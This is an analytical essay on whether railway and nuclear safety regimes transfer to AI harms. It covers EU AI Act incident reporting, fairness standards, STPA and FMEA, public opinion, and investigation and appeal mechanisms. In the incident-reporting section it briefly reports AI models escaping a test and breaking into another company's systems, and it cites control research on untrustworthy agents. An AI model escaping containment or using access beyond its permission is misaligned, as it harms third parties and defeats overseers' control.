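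Some harms to rights are largely uncontested, including those targeted by the bans that took effect this December. Few people would defend an app that makes a classmate appear naked in a photograph. The ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without freely given consent. It excludes cartoons. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Europe's legislators could write a fairly exact failure criterion for an injury to someone's dignity, helped by existing agreement about the typical case.

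### Standards bodies and questions of rights

European product law leaves most technical detail to *harmonised standards*, documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that it has met the corresponding legal requirement. A standard for lifts can limit how hard a closing door presses on a passenger, and one for hiring software might limit how far selection rates for men and women differ.

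In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that private standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. Companies can also afford to send more people to these bodies' meetings than charities can. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half the members of the main AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies.

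Defenders of the system can point out that the standards are voluntary and that judges still make the final decisions on rights. The Commission can write its own specifications if a standard doesn't adequately address fundamental rights, and national governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard. A standard could also avoid the question of fairness, for example by requiring providers to measure several error rates for each group, record which one they chose to equalise, and give their reasons.

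This answers only part of the objection. A purely procedural standard spares the committee from making ethical decisions, but it leaves the choice of fairness measure to the company that wants to sell the product, and a court may not examine that choice for years. A numerical limit would make the choice public, but the committee would have to make it. Companies would also find a voluntary standard hard to ignore if following it was the cheapest way to show they had obeyed the law.

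The committees have barely reached this problem so far. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Their first harmonised standard for the Act, published in October 2026, covers providers' quality management. The others are still in development.

### Reporting a death and reporting discrimination

The Act's nearest equivalent to a failure criterion is its definition of a *serious incident*, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how providers of high-risk systems should apply the definition.

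| Outcome in the Act's words | Latest date for a report | How the draft guidance reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 | Harm includes any injury that puts someone in hospital |
| "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | 2 days | For example, the loss of records that nobody can restore |
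| "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | 15 days, or 2 if it is widespread across countries | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale |
| "serious harm to property or the environment" | 15 days | Damage to property must exceed 5 per cent of its purchase price |

When someone dies, the provider knows from the start that a harm has occurred, but it may be less sure that its system was responsible. If AI misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, somebody has to judge whether the patient would otherwise have lived. But the provider must report the death if there is a reasonable likelihood that its system was responsible, and it can send an incomplete report and investigate afterwards.

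An infringement of rights is different because its definition contains a legal conclusion. Suppose a warehouse uses software that shortlists 30 per cent of the men who apply and 20 per cent of the women, because it asks about lifting heavy boxes. Under European law, a rule that puts women at a disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The provider could quickly measure the gap and still not know whether there had been an infringement. That depends on how heavy the boxes are, whether the warehouse could buy a hoist, and how a judge would assess those facts.

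The draft guidance contains no instruction to wait for a court ruling, and the 15-day deadline would hardly allow it. Dutch courts did not rule on SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, until 2020, six years after the legislation that authorised it. Providers will therefore have to judge for themselves whether an infringement took place. They have a strong reason to decide that none did, because reporting one comes close to admitting that someone broke the law, whereas a railway that reports a derailment admits only that a train left the track. A duty to report any large gap between groups, lawful or not, would avoid this problem, though someone would have to choose the groups and the size of the gap.

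The Commission's draft narrows the duty further by reading the word "serious" into the clause on rights, where the Act does not use it. Although a single death must be reported, the case of one woman who loses a job because of her sex apparently need not be, unless the software treats many women the same way. The reason is that authorities might otherwise receive a great many reports that need no action. The draft gives a number for damaged property but not for "large scale", which it illustrates with examples such as a credit score that excludes people with names from a certain region.

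Electricity and water companies, banks and makers of medical devices already report accidents or breakdowns under other laws, so the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a power company's AI causes a blackout, the company reports it under those other laws. In one of the Commission's examples, the company would report under the AI Act if the software used a proxy for household income and repeatedly cut off power to poor districts first.

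That software might be doing what its makers designed it to do, which fits awkwardly with the draft's description of an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Car makers have faced a similar problem. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. A newer car standard drops that assumption, because a self-driving car can hit someone even when no part has failed. Discrimination, too, often happens when every part of the software is working.

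The reporting duty in *Article 73* formally began on 2 August 2026, but it presumably has little effect for now because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI notified European regulators after its models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. They think this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

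### Can engineers' methods find social harms?

Article 9 depends on providers being able to identify risks to rights in advance. Safety engineers have well-tested methods for finding physical hazards, and Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues have examined whether two of these methods also work for social harms.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts ask how each part of a system or step of a process could fail and what would follow. They score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three scores and deal with the highest results first.

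*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts with the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators. For each control action, they ask whether a loss could result from doing it wrongly, omitting it, doing it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. They then look for why that might happen.

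In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in industry about how they managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their first reactions to the two methods. They found current practice disjointed and inconsistent. The interviewees thought the methods could give it structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. Most had not yet tried the methods on their own products, so their opinions are better evidence that people want such methods than that the methods work.

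A second study that year, *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to a text-to-image system at three stages: preparing the training data, connecting the image model to other models, and using the finished product. Neither method was designed for social harms, but both uncovered failures and hazards that could cause them. Many came from interactions between models, between the product and its users, or between development teams, so testing the image model alone could have missed them. For example, a team that removes every picture with an offensive caption might also remove many pictures that members of a minority posted of themselves, and a different team might later find that the model draws that minority badly without knowing why.

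The study is good evidence that the methods can find social hazards, but it cannot show what share they find, because nobody has a complete list to compare the results with. The methods also leave the most disputed step, judging how severe a harm is, to the analyst. Suppose an image model nearly always draws a judge as a man. A team scores this 9 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection, multiplies these by a severity score, and fixes anything with a result above 200. If the team rates the severity 3, the result is 135 and the pictures stay as they are. If it rates the severity 8, the result is 360 and the team must change them.

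### Dobbe's wider boundary

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues that many people who try to make AI fair are examining too small a system. He applies Leveson's principle that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users and institutions, and not of one component. One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will happen.

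Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police send 60 patrols to one and 40 to the other, and each patrol makes one arrest a month. The records will show 60 arrests in one district and 40 in the other. Software trained on these records will assign patrols in the same proportions, and the next month's arrests will match its prediction, so it would pass an accuracy test. An analyst who included the patrols in the diagram could see that the software was helping to produce the arrest figures used to check its accuracy.

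Dobbe analyses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal similarly. In Leveson's theory, a controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the process it controls, and a model of that process. He finds that the benefits system acted on illegitimate inputs, took no account of what an accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards for when it was wrong. A proper analysis would have called for legal protection and a fair way to dispute the result.

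This part of his argument is the most useful for contested harms. If officials are not allowed to demand repayment until a family has seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it, wrongly accused families have some protection whichever definition of bias the officials prefer. But STPA still begins with a list of losses, and Amsterdam's officials and the Participation Council would have written different lists.

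Newer trials cover a wider range of systems but have not removed this difficulty. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to three kinds of AI, from a simple statistical model to a generative one, and found that its main steps needed only modest changes. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied it to a published safety argument for keeping an untrustworthy AI agent under control, and found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Both are demonstrations by people who know the method well. It would be more convincing if separate teams analysed the same system with and without STPA and compared their findings.

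### Does bias belong under "safety"?

The AI Act mostly mentions health, safety and fundamental rights separately, but protects them with the same procedures. Researchers disagree about whether one word should cover all three. The choice affects which experts governments consult and which research gets funded.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the meaning of "safety" has broadened. Safety engineers usually use the word to mean protection from harm to health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, it has come to cover systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms to people's wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether this is progress.

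In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad meaning of AI safety, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They argue that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat work on these social harms as marginal and reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes or for a branch of engineering. They think people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, and that specialists in social harms should take part in political discussions of AI safety.

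They are right that a label is a poor reason to ignore a harm. But their definition assumes that people can recognise a harm when they see one. Two researchers could both accept the definition and still disagree about how many of the judges an image model draws should be women.

Habli and McDermid (2024) ask whether safety engineers can realistically expand their work to cover AI's moral, social and economic harms, which are less tangible than the injuries they are used to. An engineer who knows how valves fail has no training in discrimination law. McDermid and colleagues add that safety engineers judge a system in a particular setting, because the same robot poses different dangers in a care home and in a factory. General-purpose models have no single setting. However, engineers already work with doctors and psychologists on physical hazards, and could work with lawyers on the less tangible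 harms.

Politicians have used "safety" in both senses. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with a Californian bill that focused on mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang thinks a loose term is useful because it lets groups with different concerns work together. It can also hide their disagreements until someone has to write a rule.

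Britain chose the narrower meaning. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's original 2023 plans had included AI's effects on society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the government had cut bias from the institute's work without making clear who else would deal with it.

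The change is easy to defend as a division of labour. Specialists in hacking and biology are not obviously the right people to decide whether a hiring program is fair, and Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. Birtwistle's objection is still a good one, because neither regulator was set up to test AI models, and the government did not give either of them the institute's testers or its budget for social harms.

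## Why agreement on harm differs, and which parts of the regimes transfer

Britain's institute kept weapons and cyberattacks in its remit but dropped bias. These harms call for different experts, and people agree about them to different degrees. The table compares the cases on the four questions that "agreement" covers.

| Case | What counts as failure | How likely it is | How much is tolerable | Who decides |
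|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Agreed | Mostly agreed, from long records | Disputed, as over train protection | Companies, answering to a regulator |
| American reactors: core melts | Agreed | Uncertain, because melts are so rare | Numerical goals that omit evacuation | The NRC, under White House pressure |
| American reactors: small doses | Disputed | Too small an effect to measure | Disputed | The NRC, under White House pressure |
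| AI inside railways and nuclear plants | Agreed for the accident | Hard to demonstrate | Disputed: match a driver, or meet level 3? | Existing regulators |
| AI catastrophe | Agreed | Estimates from 0.1 to 20 per cent | Disputed, with no legal limit | Disputed |
| False statements by chatbots | Agreed for inventions, less so for missing context | Measurable, though reviewers differ | Depends on the user | Mostly courts, afterwards |
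| Court risk scores and welfare checks | Disputed | Calculable once someone picks a measure | Disputed | Disputed |
| Political slant and offence | Disputed | Calculable once someone picks a definition | Disputed | Mostly companies, under federal pressure |
| High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Agreed for injuries, disputed for rights | Providers make the estimate | The Act sets no level | Mostly providers |

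Agreement about what counts as a failure does not reliably predict agreement in the other three columns. Nobody defends a train crash, yet the railway industry argued for years about how much to spend on preventing one. The doubt about copying railway regulation for AI concerns only the failure column, where some AI harms are agreed and others are contested.

### Events and comparisons

Perhaps people agree about harms that are physical, easy to count, tied to a particular moment and bad in everyone's view, and disagree about harms without these features. This fits train crashes, core melts and mass deaths from a biological weapon. But physical injury matters less than these examples suggest. An invented court case injures nobody directly, yet people agree that it is a failure because anyone can check whether the case exists. The deaths of Victorian shunters were physical and countable, but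 the railway regime left them out for decades. Cancer from a small dose of radiation is also physical, but nobody can connect a particular case to a particular dose.

A needless welfare investigation is also an event that officials can count, and everyone involved in Amsterdam thought it was bad. One of the hard questions there was how such investigations should be distributed across groups. An inspector can identify a derailment by looking at one train, but nobody can tell from one defendant's file whether a risk score is unfair to Black defendants. Judging that requires comparing groups, and there are several reasonable ways to compare them.

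Railways would have the same difficulty if people judged them by comparing how they treat different groups of passengers. Suppose a company can afford new brakes on half its lines this year and starts with the busiest, which serve the richer suburbs. That order saves the most lives, but passengers on the other lines might still call it unfair, and no accident record could show whether they were right.

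The risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn distinguish uncertainty from ambiguity. In a paper for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC, 2018), Renn defines *uncertainty* as the inability to estimate accurately and precisely how a cause leads to an effect. *Ambiguity* arises when people can legitimately interpret the same data differently, or draw different conclusions about what is tolerable. Klinke and Renn recommend precaution for uncertain risks and discussion among the people affected for ambiguous ones. The risk of an AI catastrophe is mainly uncertain. The COMPAS dispute mainly involves ambiguity, since both sides had the same figures. The risk from small doses of radiation is both uncertain and ambiguous.

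*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found a similar division in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The study used several language models to break each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and compared opposing arguments. On human extinction and jobs, guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated and Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent AI is impossible, but both treat extinction as unacceptable. Definitions and values mattered much more in disagreements about AI companions. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute figures showing that an artificial companion reduced loneliness, but he questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the good that the figures were supposed to measure.

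Guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and language models did most of the sorting, although two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Speakers left about 42 per cent of their value judgements unstated, compared with 9 per cent of their factual claims, which may explain why value disputes are easy to miss.

The kind of harm also affects how strictly people want it controlled. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a civic club and risk experts about 30 activities and technologies. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest and railways 24th, while the experts ranked them 20th and 19th. Yet the groups described nuclear power in much the same way, as unfamiliar, involuntary, potentially catastrophic and dreaded.

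Dread and unfamiliarity therefore help explain why people might want a stricter limit for reactors than for trains. A rogue AI would probably score close to nuclear power on Slovic's scales. But dread does not make a harm contested, since people who dread a meltdown still agree that it is a failure. People also disagree about harms that few of them dread, such as a slanted answer about rent control.

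### What inquiries and statistics can settle

Railway harms may look obvious partly because inspectors have worked on them for almost two centuries. Published figures and inquiries presumably helped persuade people that shunters' deaths counted and that the driver at Purley was not the only cause of the crash. If so, AI today may be at the stage railways had reached in 1840, and Charlotin's list of invented court cases could be AI's early equivalent of the Board of Trade's accident returns.

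This explains fairly well how people come to agree on causes and remedies and how a regime expands to cover more victims, but it explains disputes about values less well. Researchers have followed the survivors of the atomic bombs since 1950, yet Americans still argue about ALARA. ProPublica's data on COMPAS have been public for ten years. Barenstein found a clear error in them, but correcting it did not settle which measure of fairness to use. Agreement can also come quickly. The judge in the Avianca case fined the lawyers within months because lawyers already had a duty not to mislead a court.

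An institution can sometimes provide a working rule without settling the values behind it. In 1978 four American federal agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule* for hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, officials generally treat the gap as evidence of an adverse effect. A warehouse that shortlists 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women has a ratio of two-thirds, so it would have to explain the gap. It could still defend its selection test by showing that the job requires it.

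The agencies had chosen a number at which officials would start asking questions, without deciding what fairness is, and employers worked with it for decades. The number was still as easy to calculate in April 2025, but the government no longer wanted to act on it, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal effects.

### Risk and party loyalty

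The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain such disputes by group loyalty. Their book *Risk and Culture* (University of California Press, 1982) argues that culture determines which hazards a society singles out, including nuclear power. The Lele of Zaire, for example, suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites. But as The New York Review of Books recounts, they singled out only lightning, barrenness and bronchitis for worry and action, and blamed these on particular kinds of wrongdoing. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of this research, contrasts Slovic's work on how individuals judge risks with cultural theory, which tries to explain why risks become political.

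American opinion on AI seems to have become more partisan during 2026. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults by Pew Research Center (2025), 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A year later, in a poll by YouGov (2026), 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

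Pollsters word their questions differently, which could account for some of the change. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide gap in September, when 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Over the summer, rogue agents had been in the news, and the president had come out against slowing AI down, which gave loyal Republicans a reason to worry less that was unrelated to the evidence.

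Trust in the regulator follows party even more closely. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, the figures were 54 per cent for Democrats and 70 per cent for Republicans.

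News coverage may reinforce these differences. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that left-leaning American outlets covering misinformation warned of far-right sources in training data, while some right-leaning outlets were more concerned about elections.

Party loyalty helps to explain the disputes over chatbots' politics and much of the disagreement about who should decide, but it does not explain everything. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including majorities in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. COMPAS's two standards conflict for mathematical reasons that have nothing to do with party. In Amsterdam, the politician responsible for Smart Check and the councillor who said that bias could not go into a checkbox belonged to the same party.

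### What the public fears

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts about particular harms. It found that 66 per cent of the public and 70 per cent of the experts were highly worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 per cent of each group were highly worried about bias. The two groups differed far more about job losses, which highly worried 56 per cent of the public and 25 per cent of the experts. In the 2026 survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

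Americans also worry about catastrophe, with 73 per cent very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves. Eighty-six per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

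People in other countries worry less about AI on the whole than Americans do. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in Pew's international survey 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people across countries rank cybersecurity first and generally rate bias and inaccuracy lower.

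None of these figures measures agreement about what counts as a harm. A Democrat who worries about bias may be thinking of risk scores for Black defendants, and a Republican may be thinking of Gemini's images of Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Both would be counted in Pew's 55 per cent, but they might want opposite corrections. People can also agree that something is a harm without many of them worrying about it, as happened with the shunters' deaths.

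Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, came closer to measuring agreement by asking about remedies. They surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about reasons for adjusting what AI produces. In both countries, support was strongest for accuracy and safety, and weaker for reducing bias and for showing the world as it ought to be, particularly in Germany. Agreement weakens in roughly the same order across the AI cases. But they asked about goals in general, and people who all support "reducing bias" can still disagree about a given picture of a judge.

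### Discrimination that nobody sees

The computer scientist Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, rejects the idea that discrimination is a contested harm. He argues that the public agrees people should not be treated worse because of their race or sex, and that a job applicant whom an AI system turns down on such grounds is "unquestionably harmed". In his view, the problem is that she cannot see the harm. She usually has to prove her complaint, but the system gives no reasons she could use as proof. He wants companies to disclose their code, training data, the system's objectives, and the reasons for each decision. Otherwise, he fears, a company could call its AI safe as long as the harm stayed hidden.

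Some cases fit his argument exactly. Amazon built an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Hardly anyone would defend that, but the public learned of it only because Reuters reported it in 2018, after Amazon had abandoned the project.

In other cases people could see the figures and still disagreed. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. It wrongly matched 28 members, about 40 per cent of whom were people of colour, roughly twice their share of Congress. The ACLU concluded that police should not use Rekognition. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended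 for police use.

Both sides opposed racial bias. More disclosure could have settled how many errors remained at the higher setting, but not whether a company is to blame when a customer leaves the software on a lower setting, or how many wrongly suspected people would be too many.

Deepak P. is right that there is a consensus on a principle, but a regime has to classify cases. Transparency would expose some discrimination that nearly everyone condemns, which is a good reason to require transparency. It would also expose many cases like COMPAS, where people who hold the same principle disagree about whether the system violated it.

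### The seven parts of the regime

The table shows how well each part of a safety regime would transfer to four kinds of AI harm.

| Part of the regime | Catastrophe | False statements | Biased decisions | Slant and offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure criterion | Transfers | With changes | With changes | Fails, except in extreme cases |
| Hazard search | With changes | Transfers | With changes | With changes |
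| Threshold | With changes | With changes | With changes | Fails |
| Safety case | Fails for the most capable models | Transfers for narrow uses | With changes | Fails |
| Inspection | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers | With changes |
| Incident reporting | Transfers | Transfers | With changes | Fails |
| Investigation | Transfers | Transfers | With changes | With changes |

California and New York already have a failure criterion for catastrophes, and the White House accord has a broader one for hacking. For false statements, regulators would need a separate rule for each use, such as an airline's refunds or the citations in a legal brief. For biased decisions, an official could use a threshold like four-fifths to decide when to investigate, without declaring that discrimination has occurred. For political slant, no such threshold would be acceptable to both parties. But people agree on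 extremes, such as Grok's praise of Hitler, and a regulator can check whether a chatbot treats requests alike when they differ only in political side.

In a hazard search, analysts can list a possible loss without agreeing that it would be a harm. Amsterdam's officials and the Participation Council could both have added to a shared list before the engineers started, and someone might have thought of full-time parents. The disagreement over harm would return when the analysts scored severity. For catastrophes, the difficulty is that an AI agent may cause one by a route that nobody listed.

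*Threshold.* A regulator could set a limit on catastrophic risk, but nobody could show that a very capable model met it. For false statements, the limit has to vary by use, because a nurse needs a much lower error rate than a novelist. For biased decisions, someone has to choose a measure before a limit can apply. Suppose Amsterdam had allowed a gap of 5 percentage points between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The first version of Smart Check would have passed if the city had compared the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because that gap was 4 points. It would have failed if the city had compared the share flagged among applicants not worth investigating, because that gap was 18 points. A legislature or city council could choose the measure in public, and engineers could then work to it. For political slant, a change that brings a model within one voter's limit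 may put it outside another's.

*Safety case.* A developer needs a clear criterion, threshold and use before writing a safety case. An airline's chatbot can have all three, and so can a welfare model once the city has chosen a definition of fairness. For the most capable models, developers lack the evidence that a safety case requires.

*Inspection* needs the least agreement about harm. An inspector can check whether a company is running the version of a model that it tested, whatever her views on fairness or rent control. She could also confirm that the published system prompt is the real one, though she could not certify that the model's answers are politically neutral. Inspection does need legal power, which the White House accord's auditors lack.

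A law on catastrophic AI risk could require companies to report near-misses, as railway law does, which would include incidents like AISI's. Companies could also report wrong answers that cost customers money, and biased decisions when the gap between groups exceeds a set size. Reports of political slant would mostly reflect who complains.

*Investigation.* Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, proposes that AI have investigators like those who examine air crashes, known in aviation as tin kickers because they pick through wreckage. He contrasts them with the agents in the film *Blade Runner*, who secretly hunt down and destroy rogue androids. Macrae thinks too many responses to AI failures resemble the film, because they single out one culprit, punish it and ask only which rule it broke. Crash investigators examine the whole system, including managers and regulators, and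 try to understand why odd behaviour made sense at the time, without assigning blame. They involve everyone concerned but keep control of the findings. The first independent investigation of an air crash took place in 1912, and Britain had a permanent investigation body by 1915.

Such investigators have already examined some AI failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching her phone. Federal crash investigators also blamed the driver's inattention, but they found that Uber's software did not account for people crossing the road outside a marked crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Other developers could act on those findings but could learn little from the driver's conviction.

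Macrae also reports that Uber responded by promising a safety management system for its test cars within five years, while Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations that followed a fatal crash in 2016. Without a regulator to enforce their recommendations, investigators are in the same position as the Board of Trade before the Armagh accident.

His proposal suits escaped agents and dangerous errors best, because an investigator needs an event to start from. But an investigation into a contested harm could begin with a set number of complaints or a request from a city council. The investigators could establish who chose the measure of fairness, which alternatives were rejected and which groups were never checked, and leave the judgment to others. Reporters did much of this in Amsterdam, but they could do it only because the city chose to give them its code.

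### Appeals, disclosure, courts and citizen panels

Dobbe and colleagues recommend giving people formal ways to object while developers design, train and use a system. Governments have tried several ways to let people challenge automated decisions, with mixed results.

A successful appeal can help the person who made it while the same fault continues to harm others. From 2015 Australia ran a welfare scheme, later known as Robodebt, that looked for overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the next six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had rightly claimed benefits. Tribunal members were ruling against such debts by 2017. Their rulings were unpublished, and the government did not challenge them but continued the scheme until late 2019. By then it had wrongly collected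 about A$750 million from some 380,000 people. A safety regime could treat a successful appeal as railways treat a signal passed at danger, by counting it and checking whether the same fault has affected anyone else.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit comparing selection rates by sex and race. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The rest may not have broken the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, a state audit identified at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one problem. The law also sets no limit on the gap in selection rates, so an employer can publish a large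 gap and keep using the tool. This disclosure rule would be more effective if an inspector decided who had to publish and a gap above a set size led to an inquiry.

Courts can give a binding answer, sometimes without choosing a definition of fairness. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but equality law required the force to take reasonable steps to find out, and it never had. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing even though the company kept the calculation secret. It required written warnings about the score's limits and did not say whether ProPublica's or Northpointe's standard was right. But court cases depend on somebody knowing enough to sue, and they are slow, as the six years before the SyRI ruling show.

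Citizen panels can weigh the values directly. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, with 36 members in all, considered whether an AI system should be more accurate or provide better explanations when it could not do both. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave much more weight to explanations in hiring and criminal justice. A legislature could use such findings to set different rules for different uses.

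Panels can identify common ground more easily than they can settle disagreements. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The voters agreed on most principles but split into two groups over others. The organisers trained a model on the principles that both groups supported, and it showed less bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. They left out the most divisive statements, including one about putting the common good ahead of individual rights. A company still has to train its chatbot to answer questions on which the two groups would disagree.

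A panel also needs some power. Amsterdam listened to its Participation Council on which facts to use but ignored its advice to stop. The council was only advisory, so the city was entitled to do this, but it should have told members at the start whether the decision to stop was theirs.
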